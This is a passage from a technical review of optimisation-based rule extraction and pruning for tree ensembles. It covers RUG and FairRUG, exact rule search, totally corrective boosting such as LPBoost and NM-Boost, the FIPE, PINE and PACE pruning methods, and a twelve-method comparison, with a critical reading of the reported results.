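In a case study, Lumadjeng and colleagues predicted credit risk for 395,492 loans taken out by customers of the online lender Lending Club between 2007 and 2014. About 10% of the loans belong to the rarer class, so a model that always predicts the other class is right about 90% of the time. With trees of depth 2, RUG produced seven rules with two conditions each, and an average of 1.25 rules applied to each loan. It had an accuracy of 97.6% and an F1 score of 87.5%. FSDT, with four rules, had an accuracy of 95.7% and an F1 score of 81.4%.

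Lumadjeng and colleagues then tuned the methods for accuracy. RUG now had 44 rules, still with about two conditions each, and reached an accuracy of 99.0% and an F1 score of 94.7%. DT-h came close, at 98.6% and 92.9%, but needed 256 rules with eight conditions each. However, 6.55 RUG rules applied to each loan on average, so the explanation of a single decision also grew longer, to about 13 conditions, compared with eight for DT-h.

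They also checked the seven rules against SHAP, a tool that estimates how much each variable contributed to a single prediction. For the two loans they show, the rules used variables that SHAP ranked among the most important for a boosted ensemble. Two loans are too few to tell how often this happens.

The rules rely on the amount of the last payment, the time since that payment and the time since the loan began. A lender learns the first two only after making the loan. The rules may therefore be useful for monitoring existing loans, but their high accuracy doesn't show that they could help a lender decide who should get a loan.

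### Fairness limits

A linear program can accommodate further requirements as extra constraints. Lumadjeng and colleagues use this to limit differences in error rates between groups, such as men and women. Let V(k, g) be the average loss vᵢ among training samples of class k in group g, and V(g) the average over everybody in the group. The user picks a tolerance ε and one of two limits:

- Per class: |V(k, g) − V(k, h)| ≤ ε for every class k and every pair of groups g and h.
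- Overall: |V(g) − V(h)| ≤ ε for every pair of groups g and h.

The limit per class is stricter because it restricts differences in error rates between groups within each class, even when their overall error rates are equal. Suppose a bank has 100 male and 100 female customers, and half of each group would repay a loan. If the model wrongly rejects ten women who would repay and wrongly accepts ten men who would default, both groups have an overall error rate of 10%. But among customers who would repay, the error rate is 20% for women and zero for men.

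Both limits apply to the hinge loss because the number of errors is not a linear function of the weights. Two groups can have the same average loss but different error rates. If two of ten women have a loss of 2 and the others have none, the average is 0.4 and the error rate is 20%. If eight of ten men have a loss of 0.5 and the others have none, the average is also 0.4, but the error rate is 0%.

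The model's constraints set a minimum for each vᵢ but no maximum, so the solver can satisfy a fairness limit by raising vᵢ above the actual loss in the group with fewer errors. Suppose ε is zero and two groups of ten have average losses of 0.4 and 0.1. Raising the second group's average vᵢ to 0.4 adds 3 to the objective and changes no predictions. The solver will do this whenever equalizing the actual losses would add more than 3. The fairness limit therefore works more like a penalty on unequal losses than a strict requirement.

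In RUG, a binding fairness limit also changes the samples' dual values. Samples with a positive loss get a dual value above 1 in the group with the higher average loss and below 1 in the other group. The next tree therefore concentrates on the group that the current rules predict worse.

Lumadjeng and colleagues tested RUG with these limits (FairRUG) against Lawless and colleagues' method with its own fairness constraints. The data sets cover income, reoffending (the COMPAS data on US defendants) and credit-card default. Equal opportunity, the second limit in the table, applies the per-class limit to only one of the two classes. The earlier version by Lumadjeng and colleagues defines the fairness score as 100% minus the sum of the differences between the groups' error rates on new samples.

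| Data and limit | FairRUG: accuracy | FairRUG: fairness | Lawless and colleagues: accuracy | Lawless and colleagues: fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, per class | 85.1% | 89.1% | 76.9% | 93.2% |
| Income, equal opportunity | 85.8% | 92.4% | 81.5% | 64.9% |
| Reoffending, per class | 68.5% | 51.9% | 62.4% | 17.7% |
| Reoffending, equal opportunity | 65.6% | 98.8% | 66.1% | 63.9% |
| Default, per class | 82.6% | 97.9% | 82.1% | 87.7% |
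| Default, equal opportunity | 82.5% | 98.7% | 82.4% | 89.4% |

FairRUG was fairer in five of the six comparisons and took at most 33 seconds, while the other method always reached the limit of 300 seconds. The other method was fairer on the income data, but its model predicted a low income for almost everyone, which treats the groups alike but is of little use. Its accuracy was 76.9%, when about 76% of the people in these data have low incomes, and its F1 score was 11%. The comparison favours FairRUG, however, because Lumadjeng and colleagues chose its ε from four values by cross-validation but fixed the other method's at 0.025.

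The constraints control the result only loosely. On the reoffending data, where the score was 51.9%, the error rates on new samples differed by a total of 48 percentage points, although the tolerance was at most 0.05. On data about school students, adding the per-class limit to RUG made the predictions less accurate (61% instead of 75%) and less fair (82% instead of 89%). On two other data sets, RUG was already perfectly accurate, so the limits had nothing to improve.

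The earlier version shows larger benefits for ensembles on the reoffending data. Applying RUX to the rules from gradient boosting, with an ε of zero per class, raised the fairness score from 71.0% to 97.2%, lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 73.1% and removed 92% of the rules. Across eight data sets, the same procedure raised average fairness from 81% to 89% and lowered average accuracy from 77% to 73%. These averages are probably too favourable, because Lumadjeng and colleagues chose the value of ε that worked best on the test samples. The overall limit did not improve the average fairness of gradient boosting.

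### Searching exactly for each new rule

Like RCBoost, RUG finds new rules with weighted trees. Lumadjeng and colleagues avoid an exact search because it is NP-hard and, in their view, might lead to overfitting.

Lawless and colleagues search for rules with an integer program. Their classifier has no weights and predicts the positive class if a sample satisfies any rule. The objective counts the positive samples that no rule covers and adds, for each negative sample, the number of rules that cover it. A limit on complexity keeps the rule set short. Column generation supplies the candidate rules, and a second integer program builds each one by choosing its conditions. On large data sets, they replace this exact search with a greedy method or run it on part of the data. Compared with three other rule learners, their method had the best trade-off between accuracy and simplicity on 8 of 16 data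 sets.

The difference in accuracy between this method and RUG is weak evidence about the value of exact search, because one used three rules on average and the other 42. Lumadjeng and colleagues made a more direct comparison by running RUG on the 18 two-class data sets with an integer program in place of the tree. The tree version averaged 87.4% accuracy and took 3 seconds, while the exact version averaged 86.7% and took 295 seconds. The researchers suggest that shallow trees may have avoided overfitting.

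However, the exact version reached the time limit on 17 of the 18 data sets, so it often stopped with few rules, which makes underfitting more likely than overfitting. It could also split numerical variables only at ten fixed points, and it used settings that Lumadjeng and colleagues had tuned for the tree version. The exact version was more accurate on only three data sets (diabetes and two on liver disease), but all three are small and hard to predict, which is where it should have done worst if exact search caused overfitting. The test shows that this integer program is too slow for RUG, but it doesn't support the overfitting argument.

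Boley, Teshuva and colleagues (2021), in *Better Short than Greedy*, found that exact search can improve predictions. They use gradient boosting to add one rule at a time. For squared error, the value of a candidate rule is proportional to

(sum of the current errors of the samples it covers)² / (number of these samples + s),

where the constant s discourages rules that cover few samples. A greedy method builds a rule by adding whichever condition raises this value most. Boley and colleagues instead use branch and bound, which considers all combinations of conditions but skips those that cannot beat the best rule so far.

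Suppose a rule covers four houses with errors of 10, 8, −1 and −9, and s is zero. Its value is 8²/4 = 16. Adding conditions can only remove houses, and the best subset that could remain is the first two, with a value of 18²/2 = 162. If the search has already found a rule with a value of 200, it can skip every longer version of this one. Boley and colleagues prove that the best subset always comes from one end of the list of samples sorted by error, so the search can calculate the bound quickly without trying all the subsets.

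They compared the two searches on 24 problems, with ensembles of one to ten rules. Exact search had a better average score on new data in all 24. The score was R² for numerical outcomes and, for two-class outcomes, a measure of how well the model ranks positive samples above negative ones. Most gains were small. The gain exceeded 0.01 on 14 problems and 0.03 on four.

In a model of used-car prices, for example, the exact search gained by finding a complex pattern sooner. Both searches found the same first two rules. The exact search then found that cars with 100 to 180 horsepower from 2003 to 2009 sold for less than the model predicted. The greedy search first added a simpler rule about cars from 2015 or later and found this pattern only with its fifth rule. Greedy search does worst when no variable is informative on its own. In simulations where the outcome depended only on a combination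 of all the variables, greedy rules did little better than guessing once there were many variables. Adding data did not help, but adding many more rules did.

Earlier researchers on rule learning shared Lumadjeng and colleagues' concern about overfitting, because a thorough search is more likely to find a rule that fits the training data by chance. Boley and colleagues reply that boosting already controls overfitting in a more principled way, and their results on new data support this. But they tested models with at most ten rules, so adding the best rule in each round could not make the models very complex. RUG can add dozens of rules in a single round. Exact search in each round would bring it closer to the optimum over all possible rules, where the risk of overfitting may be greater.

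Boley and colleagues also note that the advantage of exact search tends to disappear in large ensembles, probably because later rules compensate for earlier poor choices. Exact search therefore seems worthwhile for a list of up to ten rules that people will read, if the data set is small enough. In their tests, it took less than five times as long as greedy search on 13 of the 24 problems, but on one problem with only 1,470 samples it took an hour and 39 minutes instead of 44 seconds. RUG typically uses about 40 rules, and there is no good evidence that exact search would improve predictions with that many.

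## Optimising over whole trees: boosting and pruning

RUG gives each rule its own weight. An older family of methods applies nearly the same linear program to whole trees. Every tree votes on every sample, so every sample is covered, but the solver must keep or discard each tree as a whole, whether it has two leaves or a thousand.

### The margin linear program

Suppose that there are two classes, written as yᵢ = 1 and yᵢ = −1, and that each tree j casts a vote hⱼ(x) of 1 or −1. If the weights of the trees add up to one, the margin of sample i is yᵢ Σⱼ wⱼhⱼ(xᵢ). It is 1 if every tree is right and −1 if every tree is wrong. In 1998, Grove and Schuurmans proposed the weights that make the smallest margin, ρ, as large as possible:

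- maximise ρ
- subject to yᵢ Σⱼ wⱼhⱼ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ for every training sample i,
- Σⱼ wⱼ = 1, with every wⱼ ≥ 0.

The dual problem gives each sample a weight uᵢ:

- minimise β
- subject to Σᵢ uᵢyᵢhⱼ(xᵢ) ≤ β for every tree j,
- Σᵢ uᵢ = 1, with every uᵢ ≥ 0.

The sum in the dual constraint is the tree's edge, which is the weight of the samples it classifies correctly minus the weight of those it misclassifies. Solving the dual therefore finds the sample weights that minimise the best tree's edge. At the optimum, β equals ρ, and only samples with the smallest margin have positive weight. A new tree can raise the smallest margin only if its edge exceeds β, so column generation grows each new tree using the current sample weights.

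For example, suppose there are three samples. Tree 1 misclassifies only sample 3, and tree 2 misclassifies only sample 2. The best weights are one half each, which leaves samples 2 and 3 with a margin of 0. The dual gives these two samples a weight of one half each and sample 1 a weight of zero. A third tree that misclassifies only sample 1 has an edge of 1, so it enters the program. The solver then gives each tree a weight of one third. Every margin becomes 1/3, so the smallest margin rises from 0 to 1/3.

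This method is totally corrective, meaning that it readjusts the weights of all earlier trees when it adds a new one, as it did when adding the third tree reduced the weights of the first two. AdaBoost sets each tree's weight only once, according to the tree's weighted error, so a tree that later becomes redundant keeps its weight. A linear program can reduce that weight to zero, which removes the tree.

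### Why the smallest margin is a poor target

The smallest margin may depend on a single bad sample. Suppose tree P classifies 99 of 100 samples correctly and gets the last one wrong only because its label is wrong. Tree Q matches the wrong label but classifies only 49 of the other 99 samples correctly, no better than guessing. If P has all the weight, the smallest margin is −1. If P and Q have equal weight, the smallest margin is 0, so the program chooses equal weights, although 51 samples are then tied. The mislabelled sample also receives half of the total sample weight in the dual, so training of the next tree will concentrate on it.

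Grove and Schuurmans themselves reported unstable results. In 2002, Demiriz, Bennett and Shawe-Taylor improved the method by letting samples fall short of the required margin at a price. Their program, LPBoost, is:

- minimise Σⱼ wⱼ + C Σᵢ ξᵢ
- subject to yᵢ Σⱼ wⱼhⱼ(xᵢ) + ξᵢ ≥ 1 for every training sample i,
- with every wⱼ ≥ 0 and every ξᵢ ≥ 0.

This is RUG's linear program with trees instead of rules, a cost of 1 per tree and λ = 1/C. The dual caps each uᵢ at C, which limits the influence of any one sample. For any C above 1/98, LPBoost gives tree P a weight of 1 and drops tree Q, so the mislabelled sample stays misclassified.

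Even so, LPBoost often predicts less well than AdaBoost. *Boosting Revisited* cites a 2009 analysis by Shen and Li, who showed that AdaBoost can be seen as the margin program with an extra entropy term. This term spreads weight more evenly over the samples, which Shen and Li argue helps on noisy data.

### Six objectives

*Boosting Revisited* is the first large experimental comparison of totally corrective methods. It covers six of them, two of which are new:

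- LPBoost solves the program above.
- CG-Boost replaces the sum of the tree weights with half the sum of their squares, so it keeps nearly every tree.
- ERLP-Boost adds an entropy term that keeps the sample weights close to equal.
- QRLP-Boost, one of the new methods, uses a quadratic term for the same purpose.
- MD-Boost maximises the average margin and minimises the variance of the margins.
- NM-Boost, the other new method, maximises the sum of all margins and puts extra weight on the negative ones.

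With T trees, NM-Boost solves:

- maximise Σᵢ nᵢ + C Σᵢ ρᵢ
- subject to yᵢ Σⱼ wⱼhⱼ(xᵢ) ≥ ρᵢ for every training sample i,
- nᵢ ≤ 0 and nᵢ ≤ ρᵢ − 1/T for every training sample i,
- Σⱼ wⱼ = 1, with every wⱼ ≥ 0.

Here ρᵢ is the sample's margin, and nᵢ is a penalty that starts when the margin falls below 1/T. Because this threshold is above zero, tied votes are penalised too. In the example with P and Q, NM-Boost gives P at least three quarters of the weight for any value of C, and all of it if C is above about 0.02. The mislabelled sample adds one large penalty, but equal weights would add 51 smaller ones.

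The second term also helps explain why NM-Boost keeps few trees. The sum of all margins is highest when the single most accurate tree has all the weight. Giving weight to a less accurate tree lowers this sum, so the tree is worth including only if it reduces the penalties on samples that the other trees get wrong.

### The comparison on 20 data sets

The 20 two-class data sets have between 144 and 75,660 samples. Each method could grow up to 100 trees and had one setting tuned on held-out data. The standard methods were AdaBoost and two gradient boosting packages, XGBoost and LightGBM. The table gives the average accuracy on new samples and, in brackets, the average number of trees with a nonzero weight. Trees of depth 1 have a single test and two leaves.

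| Method | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NM-Boost | 0.808 (23) | 0.835 (40) | 0.838 (36) | 0.829 (11) |
| QRLP-Boost | 0.807 (58) | 0.826 (74) | 0.834 (47) | 0.827 (44) |
| CG-Boost | 0.807 (94) | 0.830 (97) | 0.835 (97) | 0.836 (98) |
| LPBoost | 0.801 (19) | 0.833 (44) | 0.831 (59) | 0.822 (41) |
| ERLP-Boost | 0.798 (24) | 0.816 (40) | 0.825 (31) | 0.830 (25) |
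| MD-Boost | 0.785 (15) | 0.812 (24) | 0.820 (23) | 0.824 (40) |
| XGBoost | 0.807 (100) | 0.838 (100) | 0.838 (100) | 0.837 (100) |
| LightGBM | 0.802 (100) | 0.836 (100) | 0.836 (100) | 0.836 (100) |
| AdaBoost | 0.799 (100) | 0.831 (100) | 0.836 (100) | 0.836 (95) |

With one-split trees, NM-Boost matches XGBoost's average accuracy using less than a quarter as many trees, but results differ widely between datasets. On diabetes data, NM-Boost scored 0.775 with four trees and XGBoost 0.761 with 100. On Californian public health insurance data, NM-Boost also kept only four trees, but scored 0.680 against XGBoost's 0.701.

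*Boosting Revisited* reports that totally corrective methods matched or beat the standard ones on 19 of the 20 data sets at depth 1. This count favours the totally corrective methods because it compares the best of six of them with the best of three standard ones. At depth 5, a standard method was significantly more accurate on three data sets, and a totally corrective method on one. At depth 10, these numbers were five and one.

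The heart disease data show one reason deep trees are a problem. A single tree of depth 10 classified all the training samples correctly, so every margin was at its maximum of 1. Four of the six programs therefore put all the weight on one tree, and their accuracy on new samples was between 0.83 and 0.85. XGBoost used 100 trees and scored 0.90. CG-Boost, which has the densest ensembles of the six, is the only totally corrective method that keeps up with the standard methods on average at this depth.

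All the methods can probably perform better than these tests show, because the researchers cut numerical variables into four ranges and converted every variable into yes-or-no form. One artificial data set has two numerical variables, so only 16 distinct samples were possible, and no method scored above 0.68. XGBoost and LightGBM would normally choose from many more thresholds.

Totally corrective boosting is also slow. At depth 1, NM-Boost took 15 minutes on average, while each standard method took less than a second. NM-Boost had to grow all 100 trees in these tests, although the program often stopped improving before then.

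The results offer little support for the theory that margins explain accuracy. The method with the largest minimum margin was not reliably the most accurate, and neither was the method whose margins varied least. LPBoost and MD-Boost also did badly when C was poorly chosen. Letting each tree cast a fractional vote according to its confidence made no significant difference.

### New weights for old trees, and optimal trees

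A totally corrective method chooses tree weights and also produces sample weights that guide the growth of new trees. To separate these effects, *Boosting Revisited* took 100 trees from a finished AdaBoost ensemble and used each program to reweight them once. At depth 1, NM-Boost kept 16 of the 100 trees and reached an average accuracy of 0.800, compared with 0.797 for the original ensemble. At depth 3, it kept 30 and matched AdaBoost's 0.831. A user who already has an ensemble of shallow trees can therefore discard most of them without reducing average accuracy.

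The paper concludes that reweighted ensembles are consistently less accurate than those whose trees were grown using the program's sample weights. Its averages support this for one-split trees, where NM-Boost scored 0.808 with its own trees. But at depth 5, LPBoost did better with AdaBoost's trees (0.838 with 47 trees) than with its own (0.831 with 59), and QRLP-Boost scored 0.834 either way. The program's sample weights thus seem to help most when the individual trees are weak.

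The researchers also replaced the usual step-by-step tree algorithm with Blossom, an exact method that finds the tree with the highest training accuracy for a given depth. A tree's edge equals 1 minus twice its weighted error, so the most accurate tree under the current sample weights also has the largest edge. Blossom therefore solves the pricing subproblem exactly.

Optimal trees often improved ensembles in the first few rounds, but they lowered the final accuracy of the totally corrective methods at every depth. AdaBoost's accuracy hardly changed. *Boosting Revisited* suggests that optimal trees resemble each other too much, so their errors don't cancel out, and that removing trees makes this worse. The experiments don't test this explanation, and overfitting could have the same effect. Boley and colleagues saw a similar pattern with their exact search for rules, which helped short lists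 but lost its advantage in large ensembles.

### Removing trees without changing any prediction

Reweighting an ensemble can change many of its predictions even when its accuracy stays the same. This matters to a bank whose staff, customers and auditors rely on the existing ensemble's decisions. Vidal and Ferry write that combinatorial optimisation can give formal certificates, which heuristics rarely provide, for tasks such as compressing a model without changing its behaviour.

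In 2020, Vidal and Schiffer showed how to build a single tree with exactly the same predictions as a whole forest. But that tree must reproduce every boundary of the forest by itself, so it tends to be more complex than the original trees. FIPE, which Emine, Forel and colleagues published in 2025, keeps the original trees and sets as many of their weights as possible to zero without changing the predicted class for any possible input, including unobserved ones.

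The number of possible inputs is infinite, but an ensemble's thresholds divide them into finitely many boxes, and the prediction is constant within each box. With eight variables and ten thresholds for each, there are 11⁸, or about 214 million, boxes. FIPE avoids listing them. As Yajima and Matsui (2026), in *PINE*, describe it, the method alternates between two integer programs:

1. Find the weights with the fewest nonzero values that reproduce the ensemble's predictions on a list of inputs.
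2. Search for an input on which the original and the pruned ensemble predict different classes. This program picks one leaf in each tree, such that a single input could reach all of them.
3. If there is such an input, add it to the list and return to step 1. Otherwise, the two ensembles agree everywhere.

Suppose three one-split trees with equal votes predict default if income is at most 30, if debt is above 5, and if time in job is at most 1, respectively. In the training data, everyone with a low income has large debts and nobody else does, so the income and debt trees always agree and outvote the job tree. The income tree alone therefore reproduces every prediction on the training data. But the search finds an imaginary borrower with a low income, small debts and a long time in the job, for whom the ensemble predicts repayment and the income tree predicts default. The debt tree alone agrees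 with the ensemble on this borrower, but not on one with a high income, large debts and a long time in the job. Once both imaginary borrowers are on the list, no combination of one or two trees satisfies all the constraints, so FIPE has to keep all three.

Yajima and Matsui tested FIPE on 12 data sets with XGBoost ensembles of 30 trees of depth 2. It removed 35% of the trees on average, leaving about 20. The share removed ranged from 3% on a data set of spam emails to 71% on one about a balance scale.

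### PINE: agreement where data are likely

Many of the inputs that restrict FIPE are impossible. On census data, the search produced a person who had only a preschool education but 13.5 years of schooling, and who had never married but was listed as a wife. On reoffending data, it produced a defendant with both no prior offences and more than three.

Yajima and Matsui therefore require agreement only where data are likely. Their method, PINE, first fits a simple probability model in which each variable depends on at most one other variable. For the borrowers, such a model could capture a link between low incomes and large debts. PINE then uses calibration samples kept out of training to set a threshold for how unlikely an input may be. Inputs that meet the threshold form the protected region, and the user chooses α, the share of new samples that may fall outside it. With 99 calibration samples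 and α = 0.2, the threshold is the score of the 80th most likely sample. PINE searches for disagreements only inside this region. If the region excludes the two imaginary borrowers, PINE can keep just the income tree.

If new samples come from the same source as the calibration samples, the pruned ensemble agrees with the original on each new sample with probability at least 1 − α. The table shows averages over the 12 data sets.

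| Method | Trees removed | Agreement on new samples |
|---|---|---|
| FIPE | 35% | 100% |
| PINE, α = 0.05 | 45% | 99.96% |
| PINE, α = 0.8 | 68% | 99.15% |

Yajima and Matsui report an improvement in compression of up to 30%, but the gain on some data sets was much larger. On software defect data, FIPE removed 6% of the trees and PINE removed 56% at α = 0.8.

At that setting, the guarantee covers only a fifth of new samples, so the 99% agreement seen in testing is not guaranteed. The agreement is probably high in large part because the pruned ensemble must also reproduce the original ensemble's predictions on all training samples.

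Pruning methods without a guarantee changed more predictions than PINE did. Yajima and Matsui tested 18 such methods, each set to keep the same number of trees as PINE. The best of them agreed with the original ensemble on 96.7% of new samples, compared with 99.6% for PINE.

Deeper trees are harder to remove because each one affects small regions that no other tree handles in the same way. At α = 0.8, PINE removed 67% of trees at depth 2 but 34% at depth 5, and its average running time rose from four seconds to more than 15 minutes. On six of the 12 data sets, it removed almost no trees of depth 5.

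### PACE: growing new trees before pruning

FIPE and PINE can use only the trees in the original ensemble. *PACE* (Akkerman, Guyard and colleagues, 2026) first grows extra trees that make the ensemble easier to prune. A linear program minimises the total weight of the trees while requiring the class predicted by the original ensemble to win by at least 1 on every listed input. This program resembles LPBoost without the ξᵢ, but uses the ensemble's predictions instead of the observed outcomes. Its dual variables serve as sample weights for growing each new tree. When no new tree lowers the total weight, an integer program selects the fewest trees from the old and new ones.

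PACE also searches for disagreements, but it can exempt inputs that look unlike the data and inputs on which the original ensemble's winning class has only a small lead. With both exemptions, random forests of 25 to 100 trees of depth 2 shrank to six trees or fewer. Pruning alone, which adds no new trees, achieves most of this reduction. Starting from 100 trees, it left eight on a cancer data set, six on one about wheat seeds and two on the reoffending data, while PACE left three, two and two. On one data set, PACE took more than seven hours and pruning alone took nine seconds.

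The exemptions matter more. On credit data from FICO, PACE needed 58 of 100 trees to match every prediction, but only three when it could ignore inputs that the forest classified with low confidence. Akkerman and colleagues defend this exemption by arguing that equally accurate models often disagree about such inputs, so the original prediction is partly arbitrary. But these inputs include the borderline applicants, who have the most reason to dispute a decision. A bank that replaced its forest with the three trees could change the outcome for any of them.

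PACE also speeds up the search for disagreements by accepting any input on which the ensembles differ, whereas FIPE searches for the input on which they differ most. With forests of 200 trees, PACE's search established full agreement on ten of 11 data sets within 20 hours. FIPE's search did so on only five of those ten.

### Simplifying each tree separately

FIPE, PINE and PACE preserve the predicted class but may change the predicted probability. A bank that sets interest rates by estimated default risk needs both to stay the same. McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2026) preserve both in *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* by simplifying each tree separately. Two trees are decision equivalent if they make the same prediction for every possible input, even if their tests look different. Replacing each tree in an AdaBoost ensemble with a smaller equivalent one changes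 neither the votes nor any probability calculated from them.

Trees contain redundant tests because the usual algorithm splits a group whenever this lowers its impurity. Suppose a test splits nine defaulters and three repayers into one group of six defaulters and another of three defaulters and three repayers. If the software resolves ties as default, both leaves vote for default, so the test has no effect on the vote.

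Redundancy can also be harder to spot, for example when reordering the tests would reduce the number of leaves. To find the smallest equivalent tree, McTavish and colleagues turn each leaf into a row of a small data set. The row records the answers to the tests on the leaf's path and marks all other answers as unknown. An exact solver then looks for the smallest tree that classifies every row correctly, whatever the unknown answers are. This problem is NP-hard, so the approach suits shallow trees. The approach gives the strongest guarantee of these methods, though the saving is modest: it removed more than 15% of the leaves from many shallow AdaBoost ensembles.

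### Counting leaves instead of trees

The number of trees is a poor guide to how much a person has to read. A one-split tree adds its weight to the score if its condition holds and subtracts it otherwise. NM-Boost's average of 23 such trees therefore amounts to a scorecard with at most 23 lines, and trees with the same condition can share a line. This is longer than the ten-rule scorecard for intensive-care stays, but each line has only one condition. A person could use it to work out a prediction by hand. But the number of trees varies widely, from four on the diabetes data to 62 on the mushroom data.

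Such a scorecard cannot express combinations of features, like a large debt that matters only when income is low. This restriction probably accounts for part of the difference between NM-Boost's accuracy at depth 1 (0.808) and at depth 5 (0.838).

A small ensemble can contain many rules if its trees are deeper. A tree of depth 5 has up to 32 leaves, so 23 such trees have up to 736, and the 36 that NM-Boost keeps on average have up to 1,152. At depth 10, NM-Boost keeps only 11 trees, its lowest number at any depth, but together they can have more than 11,000 leaves. Explaining a single prediction could then take 11 paths of ten conditions each, so the ensemble is still unreadable despite having fewer trees.

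PACE's smallest ensembles are small enough to read, since three trees of depth 2 have at most 12 leaves. But in most of the tests, all the remaining trees were new. The ensembles reproduce the forest's confident predictions on plausible inputs, but the method does not ensure structural fidelity, so they are weak evidence of how the forest reaches those predictions.

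## What the rule sets cost in accuracy, fidelity, stability and readability

All seven cases use an optimisation model, but their solvers choose different things. Set partitioning and Forest-ORE have separate rows in the table because they treat overlap differently. Every method makes a prediction for every new sample, though several need a fallback for samples that no rule covers.

| Methods | What the solver chooses | What it optimises | Can rules overlap? | New sample that no rule covers | Solver | Outcomes |
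|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleFit, Node Harvest, FIRE | Rule weights | Prediction error, with penalties or limits on the weights | Yes | Baseline value | Convex solvers; approximate for FIRE | Numerical; RuleFit and Node Harvest also classes |
| MIRCO | Leaf rules | Number of rules plus their impurity | Yes | Rule with the largest share of satisfied conditions | Greedy method | Mainly classes |
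| Set partitioning | Leaf rules | Stability score minus loss | Not on training data | Average or commonest class | Exact integer program | Numerical and classes |
| Forest-ORE | Leaf rules | Rule quality and number, with limits on error | Up to three rules per sample | Default class | Mixed-integer program | Classes |
| Limits on number and length | Nodes at which rules end | Squared error within a budget | Yes | Baseline value | Cutting planes, or one tree at a time | Numerical |
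| RCBoost | New leaf rules | Number of rules plus their impurity | Yes | Cannot occur | Linear program and weighted trees | Mainly classes |
| RUX and RUG | Rule weights; RUG also grows rules | Hinge loss plus rule costs | Yes | Default class | Linear program; weighted trees for RUG | Classes |
| Boosting and pruning of whole trees | Tree weights | Margins, or number of trees | Yes, between trees | Cannot occur | Linear and integer programs | Classes |

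Direct comparisons are rare. Birbil and colleagues tested MIRCO and RCBoost on the same 15 data sets. Bonasera and Carrizosa compared set partitioning with RuleFit and Node Harvest on 36 data sets. Liu and colleagues compared their length-limiting method with RuleFit and FIRE on 25. None of these tests included Forest-ORE or RUG.

Accuracy losses from different papers cannot be ranked, because the same method can do well in one test and badly in another. *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2020) tested RuleFit on car fuel consumption data, where it kept 40 rules and left 15% of the variance unexplained. *MOSS* (Liu, 2025) limited RuleFit to 15 rules on what appears to be the same data, and 39% of the variance was unexplained. Across all their data sets, RuleFit was the most accurate of three rule methods in the first paper and the least accurate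 of seven in the second. The two papers also used different software.

Rules lose little accuracy when the starting forest is hardly better than a single tree, as on several of MIRCO's data sets. Some papers report the loss in percentage points of accuracy and others as a share of R². A method also looks better if its score excludes the samples that no rule covers.

### Twelve methods on the same data

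The broadest comparison is the 2026 study by Mairhöfer and colleagues. It covers three groups of methods:

- Six methods fit a readable model to the forest's predictions. They are a linear model, an ordinary decision tree, CTree and MOB (trees that choose their splits with statistical tests), and GUIDE and SLIM (trees with a small linear model in each leaf).
- Two methods represent the forest by one tree. MRT picks the forest's most typical tree, and ART builds a new tree that resembles the forest's trees as closely as possible.
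- Four methods produce rules: inTrees, SIRUS, Node Harvest and RuleFit.

The researchers used a decision tree trained on the observed outcomes as a reference. They ran 11 simulations 100 times each, eight with numerical outcomes and three with classes. They also used ten-fold cross-validation on 67 benchmark data sets, 28 with numerical outcomes and 39 with classes. Each forest had 500 trees. To keep the models similar in size, they required each leaf in most of the trees to contain at least 10% of the training samples. They limited RuleFit and inTrees to about nine conditions in total and left SIRUS at its default of ten rules with at most two conditions each.

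The study measures prediction fidelity as the typical difference between the model's and the forest's predictions, or as the share of samples on which their predicted classes differ. Structural fidelity covers only which variables the models use. Size is the number of splits, conditions or coefficients, and running time is processor time. The table shows which methods ranked best on the benchmark data.

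| Aim | Numerical outcomes | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Match the forest's predictions | SLIM | inTrees, then CTree |
| Match the forest's use of variables | MRT, then SIRUS | MRT, then inTrees |
| Few splits or conditions | ART | ART and CTree |
| Predict the true outcome | SLIM | inTrees |
| Short running time | Ordinary decision tree | Ordinary decision tree |

SLIM came closest to the forest's predictions on 23 of the 28 numerical data sets. The linear model was among the three closest methods on 14 of the 28 but beat SLIM on only three. The study understates SLIM's size because it counts the splits but not the coefficients in the leaves.

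ART used only three or four splits in the numerical simulations, but it matched the forest's predictions poorly. Node Harvest and MRT were much larger, with median sizes of 103 and 671.

In a simulation where eight variables affected the outcome and 92 were noise, MRT's tree had 671 splits. It used all 100 variables, and no other method came closer to matching the forest's use of variables. Node Harvest typically used seven of the eight real variables and none of the noise. An auditor may want to know that a forest splits on noise, but Node Harvest's rules would be more useful to a scientist studying the outcome.

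A rule set that closely matches a forest's predictions can also mislead readers about which variables the forest uses. In a simulation where the class depended on whether exactly one of two variables equalled 1, RuleFit matched the forest's predictions best but used noticeably different variables.

Running time rarely matters on data of ordinary size. ART and RuleFit were the slowest, with medians of about one minute for numerical outcomes and less than half a minute for classes, but each exceeded the 24-hour limit on two of the largest data sets. Software failures were a bigger problem. Node Harvest produced results on only 13 of the 28 numerical data sets, so its ranks there come from an incomplete sample. The main archive of R packages has also removed Node Harvest, inTrees and SIRUS because nobody fixed problems found by its checks.

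### inTrees: one rule at a time

inTrees, which Deng published in 2019, was the strongest method for classification. It has no optimisation model and builds an ordered list greedily:

1. Extract the rules from the paths of the forest's trees.
2. Delete redundant conditions from each rule.
3. Add the rule with the lowest error to the list. If several are equally good, prefer the one that covers more samples, then the one with fewer conditions.
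4. Set aside the samples that this rule covers, recalculate the errors of the other rules on the remaining samples, and return to step 3.
5. End the list with a default class.

Recalculating the errors keeps the list from filling with near-copies of the same good rule. Suppose rule P covers four borrowers and is right about all of them, while rule Q covers six and is wrong about one, an error of 17%. If P is chosen first and covers three of the borrowers that Q gets right, Q has three borrowers left and is wrong about one of them. Its error rises to 33%, so a rule about different borrowers may come next.

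inTrees calculates errors from the observed outcomes, yet it agreed with the forest more closely on average than trees trained directly on the forest's predictions. Mairhöfer and colleagues suggest that compact rules may capture interactions between variables well, but they did not test this.

For numerical outcomes, inTrees and RuleFit predicted worst of all methods. For these outcomes, the study used a simplified procedure that sorted the rules once by training error and kept them in that order until they reached the nine-condition limit. Because it did not recalculate the errors as it added rules, the list could fill up with similar rules, so the poor result may be weak evidence about inTrees itself.

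The study also provides little evidence about how well RuleFit, Node Harvest and SIRUS select rules from an existing forest, because all three took their rules from new trees fitted to the forest's predictions. Only inTrees, the fourth rule method, used the forest's own paths.

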